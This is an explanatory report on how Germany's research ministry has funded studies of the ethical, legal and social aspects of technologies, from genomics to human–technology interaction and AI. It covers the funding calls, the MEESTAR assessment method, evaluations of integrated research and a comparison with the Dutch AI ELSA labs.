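# Germany's publicly funded research on ethical, legal and social aspects as a model for AI research programmes

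## How Germany has funded ethical, legal and social research beside new technologies

Research on the ethical, legal and social aspects (ELSA) of a technology is the academic study of questions the technology raises outside the laboratory, such as who may use it, who carries its risks, which laws apply and what people think of it. Ethicists, lawyers and social scientists do most of this work, usually with some help from scientists in the field. ELSA research differs from other applied ethics mainly in its funding, because the public body that pays for the technology also pays for the study of its consequences. In Germany that body is the Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF), which became the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space (BMFTR) in 2025. The ministry has funded ELSA research in the life sciences for about 25 years and has since extended the practice to other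 fields, including AI, so its approach is a possible model for AI research programmes elsewhere.

The idea came from the United States. In October 1988 James Watson, the new head of the Human Genome Project at the National Institutes of Health, announced that part of the project's budget would go to studying its effects on society. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces the funding that followed. The institutes' genome centre gave 3% of its annual budget to grants on ethical, legal and social *implications* (ELSI, still the American term) and raised the share to 5% in 1991. The Department of Energy, the project's other American sponsor, gave a steady 3% at the urging of Senator Al Gore, who told one of its officials in 1989 that setting money aside would be "a signal of whether you are really taken seriously or not". In 1993 Congress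 made 5% the legal minimum for the genome centre. By the end of the 1999 fiscal year the two agencies had spent more than $76 million on ELSI research.

A fixed share of this kind is called a set-aside. Dolan and colleagues use the term "the ELSI hypothesis" for the reasoning behind it, that a formal set-aside within the genome project's own budget was the best way to get informed policy for the project. Americans were soon arguing over how independent such a programme could be.

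The European Union took up the practice in 1994, in its fourth research framework programme, and changed the American abbreviation ELSI to ELSA. According to Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij (2014), in *Adapt or perish?*, "aspects" replaced "implications" to distance the European work from the American programme, which had a reputation for being too supportive of genomics. They add that funding agencies invented the label and researchers adopted it later. In Germany, the ministry's calls still do much to define what counts as ELSA research.

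### Three arrangements

German ELSA money reaches researchers in three ways, which differ in who picks the questions and who gets paid.

The oldest arrangement still in use is a standing funding priority for the life sciences. The ministry issues recurring calls, known as funding guidelines (*Förderrichtlinien*), that set out topics and conditions. Researchers propose their own questions and receive grants directly, with no technical project attached. A general call appeared on 19 May 2021, according to the *Leitfaden für die Antragstellung* (2023) from DLR Projektträger, an agency of the German Aerospace Center that manages funding programmes for the ministry. Another, dated 20 September 2024, covers discourse projects, which bring the public into debate on the life sciences. The agency explains it to applicants in its *Leitfaden für die Erstellung von Projektskizzen* (2024). Fraunhofer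 ISI's *ELSA research*, which introduces an evaluation of earlier discourse projects, reports that the ministry funded them between 2004 and 2021. The same priority has also funded international retreat weeks at which young researchers work on bioethics together, under BMBF's *Internationale Klausurwochen*.

Accompanying research (*Begleitforschung*) is tied to a single technical programme. In its *Rahmenprogramm Biotechnologie* (2001), which set out biotechnology funding for the decade, the BMBF promised accompanying work on the ethical, social, ecological and legal consequences so that it could judge opportunities and risks early. The technical programme determines the subject before any ethicist applies. The money goes to separate teams, who study the laboratories' work without taking part in it.

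Other ELSA work takes place inside a technical project, where an ethicist or lawyer joins the consortium as a partner. ERA PerMed, a European network of funders for personalised medicine, works roughly like this. DLR Projektträger's German text on the network's aims lists ethics, bioinformatics, biostatistics and health economics among the disciplines that should share data and results. One such German-funded project concerns the diagnosis and treatment of a drug-resistant form of epilepsy, and the medical ethicist Alena Buyx is the named coordinator for its German ELSA work. In these projects the consortium decides which questions to study, and the medical goal comes first. The ministry later made a version of this its general approach to interactive technology and called it integrated research.

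### One call, from aims to duties

BMBF's *Richtlinie zur Förderung von Projekten zum Thema „Ethische, rechtliche und soziale Aspekte …“* (2024), dated 28 October, is an example of the standing priority in practice. It covers "future topics" in the modern life sciences, as well as research in developmental biology and its possible use on humans.

The ministry wants projects to identify and analyse such questions across disciplines, and it hopes that the results will feed public debate, inform the legal framework and help to produce standards for practice. It will consider the call a success if projects have developed findings and recommendations and made them accessible to the relevant audiences, people from different disciplines have worked together or formed networks, and the results have appeared in international publications. These criteria are much weaker than the aims, because a project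 could meet all of them without any legislator or laboratory doing anything differently.

The ministry accepts applications from universities, research institutes, non-governmental organisations, patient groups, foundations, museums, and companies with a proven focus on research or science communication. They should normally apply as a consortium with distinct subprojects, a coordinator and a written cooperation agreement. Single applicants are accepted only in justified exceptions. Each project has to combine disciplines, for example law and the humanities with a natural science. The ministry does not fund conferences alone, or questions without a direct link to the life sciences.

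Applicants choose between two modules. For Module A, the ministry suggests genetically modified crops, AI in medicine, neurotechnology, synthetic biology, research with potential for misuse, and animal research, but encourages applicants to propose other topics. Module B is narrower and covers embryos, stem cells, embryo models grown from stem cells, and artificial eggs and sperm. The ministry says it chose these topics because society and science have changed since Germany passed its Embryo Protection Act in 1990 and its Stem Cell Act in 2002. It also says it favours the development of modern therapies, for instance in reproductive medicine, so applicants to Module B write their own research questions already knowing the ministry's preference.

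Selection has two stages. Applicants first send an outline to DLR Projektträger, in this case by 4 February 2025. In BMBF's *Leitfaden zur Erstellung von Projektskizzen* (2024) the ministry limits it to 15 pages for a consortium and 10 for a single project, and requires English. An independent panel of experts then scores the outlines on:

- relevance to the aims of the call, and fit with its subject and conditions
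- scientific and methodological quality, including the mix of disciplines
- the expertise of the team and the realism of its timetable
- how well the project involves patients and other affected groups
- the plan for getting results into practice
- the budget

Successful applicants write a full proposal. The agency mainly checks whether the costs are necessary, how the applicants plan to use the results, and whether the proposal meets any conditions the panel set. No applicant has a legal claim to a grant, even with a high score.

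A grant runs for up to three years. It can cover all eligible costs at a university, plus a flat 20%, while companies must contribute a share. Grantees should publish with open access, either immediately or after an embargo of at most 12 months, and deposit their data for reuse where possible. They plan how they will communicate with the public and, normally, how they will inform politicians. They also have to give the ministry whatever data it needs to check the programme's success. The duty that most affects the research itself is to involve patients and other interested groups. The ministry wants them involved from the wording of the research question onwards, and the panel grades the plan for this.

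The guideline sets no total budget. The only limits per project are European state-aid limits of €25 million and more, which an ethics project is unlikely to reach.

### Genomics

German funding for research on ethical, legal and social aspects (ELSA) began with the human genome. In April 2001, the federal research ministry (BMBF) wrote in its biotechnology programme that it had "further expanded" its support for ELSA research on the genome. The ministry was also financing a reference centre that collected documents on ethics in the life sciences, while the German Research Foundation (DFG), the main funder of university research, funded projects. That passage gives no sums, but the programme announces an extra 350 million Deutschmarks over three years for genome research against disease, from the sale of telecommunications licences.

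The ministry stated its motives openly in the programme. It held that far-reaching uses of genetic engineering must not go ahead against the wishes of the broad majority of consumers, and it wanted clear ethical limits for biomedical research. It also wanted a biotechnology industry, which it believed would require, among other things, greater public acceptance of the products. Both motives have remained part of the funding, and critics tend to focus on the second.

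From 2005, a network called ERA-SAGE linked the agencies that funded ELSA research on genomics in several countries. In 2009, Germany, Austria and Finland launched ELSAGEN, a joint programme for collaborative research on the ELSA of genomics and related sciences.

GenomELECTION, a later project, is a clearer example of what this money funds. It ran from October 2016 to the end of 2019 and dealt with genome editing, a family of methods (CRISPR/Cas9 is the best known) for changing DNA at a chosen place. *The interdisciplinary research project GenomELECTION*, from Martin Luther University Halle-Wittenberg, describes three subprojects, on ethics, law and science communication. The university's ethicists and lawyers worked with communication researchers from the natural history museum in Berlin. They studied professional uses in crops and gene medicine, as well as hobbyists who do biology outside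 professional laboratories. This ELSA project had its own research questions and grant. Scientists who had helped to discover the editing methods sat on its advisory board, but no laboratory was a partner.

### Synthetic biology

Synthetic biology is the engineering of biological systems that do not exist in nature. The ministry funded the German project Engineering Life to study it from October 2010 to 2013, with DLR Projektträger as the managing agency. Medical ethicists at Freiburg coordinated the project. They wanted to know what the field means for ethics, philosophy and theology, what its opportunities and risks are, and whether German law was adequate to deal with those risks. ITAS, an institute for technology assessment in Karlsruhe, ran one of the five subprojects and describes it in *Engineering Life*. The subproject covered the field's environmental, health, security and economic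 effects, and the visions of the field that scientists and others were circulating.

The partners included a theology faculty, a medical school and Freiburg's Centre for Biological Signalling Studies, a laboratory centre that does some synthetic biology. In this case a laboratory centre joined an ethics project, whereas integration is usually pictured as an ethicist joining a technical consortium.

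In *Synthetic biology in the view of European public funding organisations*, Pei, Gaisser and Schmidt (2012) compared Germany and five other countries by interviewing 11 representatives of funding agencies in September and October 2009. Only the United Kingdom had an established scheme for funding both synthetic biology and related ELSA research. One of its research councils was encouraging applicants to study ethical and social issues alongside the science. Switzerland had synthetic biology laboratories but hardly any funding for ELSA research, while Austria had several ELSA groups but almost no synthetic biologists.

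Germany had ELSA researchers and money to fund them, but the two were not being matched, and the agencies spent less than was available. Pei and colleagues attribute this partly to disagreement over what synthetic biology is. The ministry saw a clear need for accompanying ELSA work but had not yet funded any project directly linked to synthetic biology. The evidence for Germany is thin, consisting of two half-hour telephone interviews with people who were not speaking officially for their agencies, and it predates Engineering Life by a year. Still, it suggests that setting money aside is not enough unless researchers apply for it, and the British councils seem to have been better at getting them to apply.

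### Nanotechnology

Safety research and public dialogue on nanotechnology are easily mistaken for ELSA research. Testing whether manufactured particles damage lung cells is safety research, as is the German project NanoCare. Inviting citizens to discuss the technology, as the Dutch government did between March 2009 and January 2011, is public dialogue. ELSA research addresses questions such as who should be liable for harm that appears after twenty years. The ministry's 2001 biotechnology programme similarly treats biological safety as a research field separate from ethics and law.

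The clearest case of nanotechnology ELSA funding is Norwegian. Norway's research council set up a programme in 2002 for the ELSA of nanotechnology, biotechnology and neurotechnology, and devoted its second phase, from 2008 to 2014, to nanotechnology and new materials. The evidence for Germany is only indirect. The 2001 programme, which promised accompanying research, included nanobiotechnology. Dolan and colleagues also report an argument that the ERA-SAGE countries, including Germany, began to extend ELSA work to nanotechnology and other new fields from 2005. Neither piece of evidence includes a budget or a project count, so there is no basis for calling the German effort thin or holding it up as an example.

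### Did Germany ever fix a share?

Other countries have specified the share of funding that goes to ethical, legal and social research. The Dutch government earmarked 4% of the €189 million it gave to genomics in 2001, or about €7.6 million, and in 2004 the Netherlands Genomics Initiative raised the share to 5% of its budget. Part of this money paid for a centre that housed some 50 ELSA projects. Norway's later programmes for biotechnology and nanotechnology allotted between 2% and 5%.

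Germany does not appear to reserve a percentage of its technology funding for ELSA research. The 2024 guideline sets none, and Dolan and colleagues, who collect the American, Dutch and Norwegian figures, record none for Germany. Their table gives only examples, so some German programme may once have had one. Germany did have dedicated money, though. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists two German agencies among the eight in ERA-SAGE with funds specifically for the ELSA of genomics. A percentage matters most when a technology budget grows quickly, because the ELSA money grows with it automatically, whereas German ELSA researchers have to wait for the ministry to decide on another call.

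### What the ministry pays for now

In November 2025 the ministry hosted a two-day meeting of the ELSA projects it was funding in the life sciences. DLR Projektträger's *8. Statusseminar ELSA in den Lebenswissenschaften* (2025) lists 46 of these projects.

| Strand | Projects |
|---|---|
| Neuroscience | 13 |
| Discourse projects | 10 |
| Personalised medicine | 8 |
| Open topics | 8 |
| Future topics | 7 |

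The strands are funded through separate calls. *8. Statusseminar ELSA der Lebenswissenschaften* (2025), DLR Projektträger's poster volume, lists each project with the guideline that funds it, and neuroscience alone has several guidelines. The seven "future topics" projects appear to be the first funded under the 2024 guideline, nine months after its deadline. One studies models of the human embryo, as intended under Module B. Others deal with new plant breeding techniques, viruses that kill resistant bacteria, and generative AI in biomedical research.

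The term "ELSA" has come to cover a wide range of research. In DecEnt, a project on technologies that help people make better decisions, philosophers are working out what would count as supporting someone's autonomy, designers are testing a prototype chatbot, and neuroscientists are investigating whether deliberately getting into cold water makes people feel more autonomous.

Genomics is still present, with projects on screening newborns and on gene therapies, but no title mentions synthetic biology or nanotechnology. Twelve of the 46 mention artificial intelligence. Funding seems secure for now, since the government's research report still presents ELSA as a funding priority within health research (Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation, *Gesundheitsforschung*, 2026). The participants were less sure of the field's direction and spent the second afternoon in a workshop on it.

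Nearly all of the AI projects concern medicine or biomedical research, because the funding calls require it. The requirement is flexible enough to include a discourse project that addresses generative AI and sexualised violence as "challenges for the life sciences". But a proposal on AI in hiring or policing would not have been eligible under the 2024 call.

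## How the practice reached artificial intelligence

AI also entered ELSA funding from outside the life sciences, through human–technology interaction, the ministry's funding field for assistance systems, robots and other interactive devices. There, the ministry first funded separate accompanying studies, as it had in biotechnology, but soon decided that ethical questions had to be considered earlier.

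### Assistance systems for older people

In 2009 the ministry started a programme on technology to help older people live healthily and independently, and selected 18 technical projects. It also commissioned four accompanying studies for the whole programme. The January 2013 BMBF brochure *Von der Begleitforschung zur integrierten Forschung* lists what these studies produced.

| Study | Period | Main results | How the projects used them |
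|---|---|---|---|
| User involvement | 2009–2010 | 24 cards describing typical users, 14 methods for involving them | Three workshops, summer 2010 |
| Liability and data protection | 2010 | A matrix for working out which legal issues apply | Vouchers for legal advice |
| Business models | 2010 | An estimate of the market | Workshops, summer 2011 |
| Ethics | 2012 | 15 guidelines and an assessment tool, MEESTAR | Trials, end of 2012 |

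The data protection authority of Schleswig-Holstein carried out the legal study and concluded that each assistance system needs its own legal assessment. The ministry therefore gave the projects vouchers for advice from specialist lawyers. Some projects asked about data protection and liability, while others asked how to protect their own product rights or whether their device counted as a medical product. The business study estimated the potential market at €30 billion to €80 billion, depending on the assumptions, but found that people were willing to pay only €1 billion to €5 billion.

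The ethics study ran from January to October 2012, and several research projects on care first tried MEESTAR at the end of that year, three years after the programme began. Grants in this field often run for about three years. If the original 18 projects had grants of that length, their engineers had probably made most of the important design decisions before anyone gave them a method for examining those decisions.

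*Ethische Fragen im Bereich Altersgerechter Assistenzsysteme* (Manzeschke, Weber and colleagues, 2013) refers to the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easy to change while its consequences are still hard to predict, and very hard to change once it is established. Starting ethical research earlier doesn't solve the dilemma, because the consequences are still uncertain, but it lets engineers act on what they can foresee.

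### MEESTAR, applied to a fall sensor

MEESTAR is a German acronym for a "model for the ethical evaluation of socio-technical arrangements". In practice it is a structured group discussion, ideally a workshop, about one device in one setting. Participants consider seven dimensions: care, self-determination, safety, justice, privacy, participation in society, and self-understanding, meaning how people see themselves (for instance as old or ill). They look at each dimension on three levels, for the individual, for organisations and for society as a whole. This gives 21 combinations, and the group can place each of them at one of four stages:

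- **Stage I:** the use raises no ethical concerns.
- **Stage II:** the use is ethically sensitive, but people can deal with this in practice.
- **Stage III:** the use is extremely sensitive and needs constant attention, or else nobody should introduce it.
- **Stage IV:** the group should reject the use on ethical grounds.

Manzeschke and colleagues adapted these stages from a scheme for judging genetic interventions in humans, so some of the thinking about genetics carried over into the ethics of interactive technology. They deliberately included no positive stages, because their minimum requirement is that assistance systems should do little or no harm, and they did not want participants to offset a harm against a benefit elsewhere in the grid.

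Suppose that a company wants to install a sensor in the flat of an 84-year-old woman who lives alone. The sensor detects falls and automatically calls for help. A workshop might grade it as follows, although this example and its grades are only an illustration:

- **Safety, individual level:** Help would arrive sooner, but she might become less careful, or feel safer than she is. Stage II.
- **Privacy, individual level:** A camera in the bathroom would be at stage III or worse. A pressure-sensitive floor that transmits nothing except an alarm might be at stage II.
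- **Self-determination, individual level:** The study's guidelines say that users should be able to switch a system off. Without a switch, the sensor would be at stage III. If she had dementia, the guidelines would also require a separate assessment that considers what she would presumably want.
- **Care, organisational level:** Her care service might visit less often because the sensor is watching her. Stage III.
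- **Justice, societal level:** If insurers refuse to pay, poorer people will go without. Stage II or III.

The workshop produces a list of problems and possible solutions rather than a sum of these grades. Solutions might include a floor sensor in place of the camera, an off switch, and an agreement that the visits will continue. The practical argument for holding the workshop early is that engineering decisions, such as those about the camera and the switch, cost less to change on paper than in a finished product.

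MEESTAR has limits that matter for AI. Participants need to know, for example, who pays, how reliable the system is and what data it transmits. They judge the device in its actual setting and do not compare it with a hypothetical alternative, such as more visits from a carer. Their verdict holds only for a limited time, so they have to repeat the exercise as circumstances change. A general-purpose AI model has no single user, setting or payer, so workshop participants would have little to grade. The method would be much better suited to a care home that wants to use such a model for a particular task.

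### From accompanying to integrated research

In the January 2013 brochure, BMBF concluded from the accompanying work that ethical, legal and social aspects are essential to the success of projects in human–technology interaction, that innovations that take account of them have better chances on the market, and that projects should therefore integrate them as early as possible. The ministry promised to apply this approach, integrated research, to its next programme, from project design and selection to the research itself.

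The reasoning is largely commercial, and little evidence supports it. The brochure does not compare products developed with and without ELSA work, and MEESTAR had only just had its first trials. The case for starting early is stronger because it depends on when engineers make decisions, not on how well the products sell.

The ministry had already begun to change its calls by then. *Innovationsimpuls „Integrierte Forschung“* (Stubbe 2018), a discussion paper from the agency that managed the funding, reports that every call in the programme "Technik zum Menschen bringen" ("bringing technology to people") since 2012 has asked projects to address ELSA. The ministry first intended the requirement for ethically sensitive fields, such as technology for vulnerable groups, and then extended it to all projects and technologies. The programme was much larger than a pilot scheme, as an online survey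 for its evaluation covered 795 sub-projects.

The calls name a few priorities, such as involving users, but otherwise leave topics and methods to the projects. Stubbe sees this as an opportunity. An ethics committee enforces existing norms, whereas the ELSA partner in a consortium is supposed to study how norms work and whether they apply. That research may disrupt the project and even lead the partners to revise its aims. Stubbe also warns that this does not happen automatically, and advises applicants to include ELSA questions when they first develop the project idea.

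The effect of this freedom is visible in a group of 14 projects on systems that detect emotions and social signals, for which the ministry provided €22.3 million. The managing agency, VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik, describes several of them in its guide for new applicants, *Handreichung zur Umsetzung von ELSI in der MTI-Forschung*.

KOMPASS, which ran from April 2015 to March 2018, worked on a virtual assistant to guide people with cognitive impairments through the day. It had a budget of €2.08 million, of which the ministry paid 98%. The consortium included lawyers from a university of applied sciences, as well as a large charitable foundation that runs homes for older and disabled people. The partners hired Manzeschke's team to run two MEESTAR workshops for everyone in the project and planned to turn the results into guiding principles for the design. One open question was how emotional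 the assistant should be. It could be a talking calendar, a reserved helper, or a conversation partner that reacts with feeling.

INEMAS, a driver-assistance project, instead set up an ELSA advisory board with internal and external members to follow design decisions throughout the project. The project's partners, including the carmaker Audi, wanted to use pattern-recognition algorithms to classify a driver's emotional and social state so that the car could adapt its warnings.

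Both projects were working on what most people would now call AI. The ministry's ELSA requirement therefore covered some AI research years before ChatGPT, though it applied because the systems interacted with people, not because they were AI. The requirement was also easy to meet, and a project could do much less than KOMPASS and still comply. The agency reports that many projects had ethical, legal or social expertise in the consortium from start to finish, but it also accepts individual workshops, interviews, user studies and regular consultation of an ethics committee.

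### Later work on AI

BMBF announced the successor programme in *Miteinander durch Innovation* in December 2020. The ministry planned to spend about €70 million a year until 2025 on interactive technologies for health and quality of life, a sum that covers both the technology and the ELSA work. AI appears throughout the programme, for instance in household robots, virtual assistants and learning systems. The ministry kept integrated research as the general approach and added environmental and social sustainability to the questions that projects should consider from the start. It also proposed a research cluster on integrated research itself.

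One project in this cluster was ESTER, which ran from April 2021 to August 2024. According to Universität Tübingen's *ESTER*, the researchers studied the ethical and social questions that integrated research itself raises. They also dealt with a practical difficulty for funders. If a call leaves the method open, reviewers need some way to tell a serious plan from a token one. Spindler (2023), in *Evaluationskriterien*, proposes six criteria for judging an application:

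1. The applicants designed the project with ethical, legal and social aspects in mind, including the problem it is meant to solve.
2. They give reasons for the expertise they include or leave out, and the form of cooperation allows meaningful work.
3. The whole team is responsible for integration, and the work plan links the tasks of developers and ethicists.
4. The plan specifies what integration means at each point, for example whether partners inform each other or decide together, and names typical problems.
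5. The team returns to these questions repeatedly, with methods adapted to the project.
6. The team evaluates the integration while the project is running.

The fourth criterion is probably the most useful to a funder, because "integration" can mean anything from a monthly update to a veto. All six criteria concern the process, so a project could meet them without changing its product. They appeared eleven years after the ministry first required ELSA in its calls.

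Other researchers in the cluster developed ADMIRE, a tool for examining what developers take for granted about people and machines. Manzeschke and Assadi (2026), in *ADMIRE*, argue that established approaches, including ELSA, concentrate on explicit knowledge such as laws and survey results. Engineers also have unspoken ideas about what users need and what a robot can give them, and a product may fail if users do not share those ideas. ADMIRE is meant to make these ideas explicit. It suits conversational AI and social robots well because people disagree about what kind of thing these are.

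Hochschule der Medien's *ELSI-SAT* describes a ministry-funded project to develop software that identifies the ethical, legal and social implications of a research project from a questionnaire. The developers also want to find out whether the software can help decide if a project needs its own ELSA expertise or can rely on outsiders, such as an ethics committee. A large AI programme would need some way to sort projects like this, because there are unlikely to be enough ethicists for every project. The risk is that applicants will treat the questionnaire as the whole of their ELSA work.

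Some German research deals with the consequences of AI more directly. The KIMeGe studies are about AI and society in general. DESIREE examines digital systems that support medical decisions. According to Fraunhofer ISI, its three case studies cover kidney medicine, surgery and nursing. The researchers want to draw general lessons from these cases about developing, using and managing such systems responsibly. The lessons may well apply to decision support in courts or job centres, but all three cases are from health care.

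### ELSA in AI policy

The ministry's AI budget grew much faster than its budget for interactive technology. According to BMBF's 2023 AI Action Plan, the AI budget was €17.4 million in 2017 and €280.4 million in 2022, with €427.2 million planned for 2023. The plan listed 50 current measures and announced at least 20 more.

ELSA research has a small place in the plan. In a chapter on public dialogue and multidisciplinary research, the ministry promised to advance accompanying research on the ethical, legal and social implications of AI and feed the results back into AI research. It also announced an interdisciplinary project on AI systems that society can trust, and an "opportunity-oriented" assessment of AI's effects. The ministry gave no sum for any of this in the chapter, although elsewhere in the plan it specified €61 million a year for its AI competence centres.

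For AI, the ministry chose the older term, *Begleitforschung* (accompanying research), ten years after it had announced the move from accompanying to integrated research. The promised feedback would bring the two approaches closer together, but a promise to fund separate studies does not require a machine-learning group that receives a grant to address ethical, legal and social aspects itself, as the funding call does in human–technology interaction.

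A set-aside would have made a considerable difference. If the ministry had reserved 5% of its AI budget for ELSA research, the share the US Congress fixed for the genome centre, ELSA research on AI would have had about €0.9 million in 2017 and €21 million in 2023.

By 2023 the German practice was well established in health research and interactive technology, but much less so in AI research generally. The successor programme belongs to the federal framework for health research, which ties even the interactive projects more closely to medicine and care. The Action Plan predates the 2025 change of government and the renaming of the ministry, so it is weak evidence of what AI funding calls require today.

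### The Dutch ELSA labs

The Netherlands has applied the ELSA idea to AI more directly. *What's Economics Got to Do with It?* (Ryan and Blok, 2025) describes a scheme of 30 ELSA labs for AI, funded through the Dutch AI coalition. Each lab has €2.2 million for five years and about 20 researchers, or roughly €66 million and 600 researchers in total. The labs specialise in areas such as defence, farming and food, poverty, the media and health. They must involve companies, universities, civil society and government.

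A Dutch lab starts from an area of life that AI is changing, whereas a German integrated project starts from a device that a consortium wants to build. Dutch labs can therefore study AI in welfare or defence, for which the German life-science and health programmes have little room. A lab of 20 people can also develop more expertise than a single ELSA partner in a technical consortium. But the German partner works alongside the engineers while they make decisions. Researchers in a Dutch lab have to find developers who will listen to them, and the rule on involving companies only partly solves this problem.

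Ryan and Blok, who work in the Netherlands, also propose a change to the ELSA model for AI. Their literature search found 16 relevant papers on ELSA. Ten did not mention economics, three touched on it indirectly, and three argued that ELSA researchers should pay it more attention. Ryan and Blok think this is a serious gap, because large companies invest heavily in AI and some have lobbied against regulation. They want researchers to consider economics in everything they do, from anticipating problems to working with stakeholders. They think adding it as a fourth pillar beside ethics, law and social questions would distort the purpose of ELSA. The German programme of 2009 included a business study from early on, but the study was meant to help the projects sell their systems. Ryan and Blok want researchers to examine how commercial interests affect whether companies behave responsibly.

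### Companies that take no grant

A grant condition applies only to those who take the grant. Audi took part in ELSA work because it joined a publicly funded consortium, but only for that project. Funding guidelines therefore do not apply to a company that trains a frontier model with its own money.

In its AI Action Plan, Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF) noted that large American or Chinese companies develop most generative models and keep them closed. It put private investment in AI in 2022 at $47.4 billion in the United States and $2.35 billion in Germany, while its own AI budget that year was €280 million. The ministry also observed that AI research is moving into private companies, and warned that socially important topics, including the social and ethical effects of AI, could receive less attention as a result.

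Public funders have some influence beyond their grantees. Researchers who have worked with ethicists may later take jobs in industry, and legislators can use what ELSA projects find. The ministry also wants to give companies, especially start-ups, better access to publicly funded supercomputers, and it could attach ELSA conditions to that access as well as to grants. But such conditions would affect small companies most, since the largest developers have their own computers.

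Only the law can impose requirements on a company that seeks nothing from the state. The ministry supported the risk-based approach of the EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation in 2023, but it wanted the Act to regulate the use of AI and to make special rules for research. Depending on how widely such rules apply, a company's privately funded research might not be covered by either the Act or the conditions attached to public grants.

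## The case that it works, and what the evaluations measured

Supporters of integrated research want an ELSA partner to work inside the technical project, not just an ethicist whom the engineers can consult. They think the partner can uncover a wrong assumption while it is still easy to correct and help the engineers build something that suits its users. They also say the partner's questions will sometimes change what the project is trying to build.

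In his 2018 discussion paper, Stubbe argues that ELSA knowledge achieves little if it only legitimises or regulates research that would have gone ahead anyway. He thinks the ELSA partner should do original research with the technology as its material, looking for open ethical, legal and social questions much as engineers look for technical ones. He describes these questions as potential "disturbances" (*Störfaktoren*) that can be creative. They may cast doubt on an established routine or reveal an unexpected effect.

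According to Stubbe, a disturbance becomes useful because the partners have to discuss it and work out a response together. A public grant gives them room to do this by shielding them from most market pressure. The questions also need to be specific, because an engineer can do little with a general warning about privacy but can act on a proposal to delete camera images after one minute.

Stubbe thinks an ethics committee cannot turn an objection into a new design idea in this way, because it stands outside the project. He doesn't discuss the committee's power to refuse approval for a study, which is an advantage over an ELSA partner, who can only persuade. A project that tests a device on patients will probably need both.

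He also admits that while methods for involving users generally work well, it is harder to get all the partners to treat ELSA questions as their own. He recommends continuous joint work, such as shared work packages and internal workshops.

### The 2018 survey

The paper draws on interviews with consortia, expert opinions and an online survey. Partners in funded consortia reported the following results of their ELSA work:

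| Share | What respondents reported | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | They came to know and value the other partners' perspectives | Cooperation |
| 86% | They dealt successfully with ethical, legal or social aspects | Verdict on their own work |
| 83% | They understood users' requirements better | Learning |
| 75% | They developed interfaces better suited to users | Design |
| 71% | The product had a better chance of lasting use | Forecast |
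| 68% | They observed concrete improvements for a group of users | Effect on users |
| 57% | The work led to publications on ELSA topics | Academic output |
| 49% | A new path of technical development opened up | Design |
| 47% | The product was now more successful commercially | Commercial effect |
| 32% | The problem was more social than technical | New view of the problem |

Stubbe concludes that the effects on design are more than isolated anecdotes. The last figure is the most interesting for his argument, because a consortium that finds that its problem is mainly social has a reason to stop building its device and try something else. But he does not report how many consortia did so, or how many of the 49% followed the new technical path.

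The commercial figure looks too high. Hönicke, Kreutzer and colleagues assessed the same programme for the consultancy Technopolis in *Evaluation des Forschungsprogramms des Bundesministeriums für Bildung und Forschung* (2024). They found that only about a quarter of the companies had earned money from their results or expected to within three years of the grant ending. The two surveys had different respondents, but many of those surveyed in 2018 were probably predicting success rather than reporting it.

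Outsiders cannot check the 2018 figures, because the evaluation behind them is not public. The number of respondents is also uncertain. Stubbe gives n=795 and explains that the survey covered the consortia's sub-projects, meaning each partner's share of the work. The 795 could be the number of answers received or the number of sub-projects the survey was meant to reach, in which case the percentages could be based on far fewer answers.

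Stubbe worked for the agency that ran the programme. His respondents held grants the agency managed, and many presumably wanted another, so they had little reason to call the compulsory ELSA work pointless. The published questions also favour positive findings. The evaluators developed them from interviews, and all ten describe something a project gained or learned. None is about delays, costs or ELSA work that changed nothing.

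### The 2024 evaluation

Hönicke and colleagues completed their evaluation in October 2024, and their report includes the full questionnaire and the interview guides. The ministry had commissioned them to evaluate the whole programme, including its economic results and administration, so ELSA is only a small part of the report. They invited the leaders of all 979 sub-projects to take a survey and received 432 usable responses, 394 of them complete. They also interviewed 54 people from 25 projects and wrote case studies of ten.

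Of 179 respondents, 80% said that their project had large or very large technical value for its field, 63% said the same of its social value, and about half said so of its ethical value. Respondents were rating the project as a whole, so the last two figures do not measure the ELSA work on its own. One project, MobILe, developed a robot arm to help people drink on their own when they cannot use their hands, and such a device has social value whether or not an ethicist belongs to the consortium.

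The interviews are more informative, because the evaluators asked directly how ELSA had influenced development and product design. In several projects ELSA was central to the design, for instance by making the product accessible to people with poor eyesight or limited mobility. The discussions also exposed differences in language, such as technicians and nurses meaning different things by "autonomy". Some interviewees wanted separate ELSA work packages so that nobody could reduce the task to a checklist.

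Interviewees in two projects saw no benefit from the ELSA work. The data they needed already existed, so questions about collecting it no longer arose, and they came to see the requirement as an obstacle. This is a narrow idea of ELSA, because reusing data can raise ethical questions too. But a funding call that requires ELSA work without specifying its content will sometimes get this response. Another interviewee pointed out that interdisciplinary work inevitably takes more time and loses some of the depth each discipline would reach alone.

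The programme also paid for accompanying projects to support the others, but some interviewees complained that the teams running them made contact too late. Teams that were supposed to help with studies of user acceptance, for example, arrived after the technical projects had worked out their own methods. The 2012 ethics study had also come too late for many engineers.

Hönicke and colleagues recommend making ELSA a firmer part of future funding calls. Consortia should include a partner with proven expertise, or have access to it through advisory services or accompanying projects. They should also allow time at the start to agree on terms, and ideally ask users for their views before applying. For fast-moving fields such as AI, the evaluators suggest that the ministry consider more agile forms of funding alongside its usual calls.

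The evaluators also conclude that numerous project examples confirm the programme's assumption that interdisciplinary research with users and systematic attention to ELSA improve human–technology interaction. "Confirm" is too strong, because the examples only establish that this can happen. The evaluators add that early ELSA work helps to save money, but they give no figures. They also count greater acceptance among users as a success, a measure that some critics reject.

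### Projects that changed course

The case studies contain the best evidence for Stubbe's argument, because they describe particular decisions.

ErgoVR is the clearest example. Its partners developed a virtual-reality tool that helps companies plan factory workplaces that are easier on workers' bodies. The tool tracks body movements, and during the project the partners realised that employers could misuse this to monitor their staff, so they changed some of its features. The company that led the project now sells the tool. Hönicke and colleagues do not specify which features changed or who first noticed the danger. A customer's works council might well have raised the same objection later, in which case the benefit was dealing with it before the product went on sale.

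In RoMi, a project on a robot for care homes, the researchers found that fetching and carrying things also gave nurses a mental break. They concluded that the robot should not take over all of these errands, which had seemed an obvious task for it. An engineer who only timed the nurses' tasks would have missed this. The finding has had little practical effect so far, because at the end of the project the robot could still do too little for care homes to adopt it.

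A centre in Nuremberg, PPZ Nürnberg, tested existing care technology in hospitals and care homes. A system that signals when residents leave the building produced false alarms, which an improved antenna stopped. Powered exoskeletons, which help staff lift patients, carried too great a risk of injury, so the centre replaced them with unpowered ones that staff can wear under their clothes. The centre's ELSA board, which included care managers and researchers, also raised questions about product safety and workplace law.

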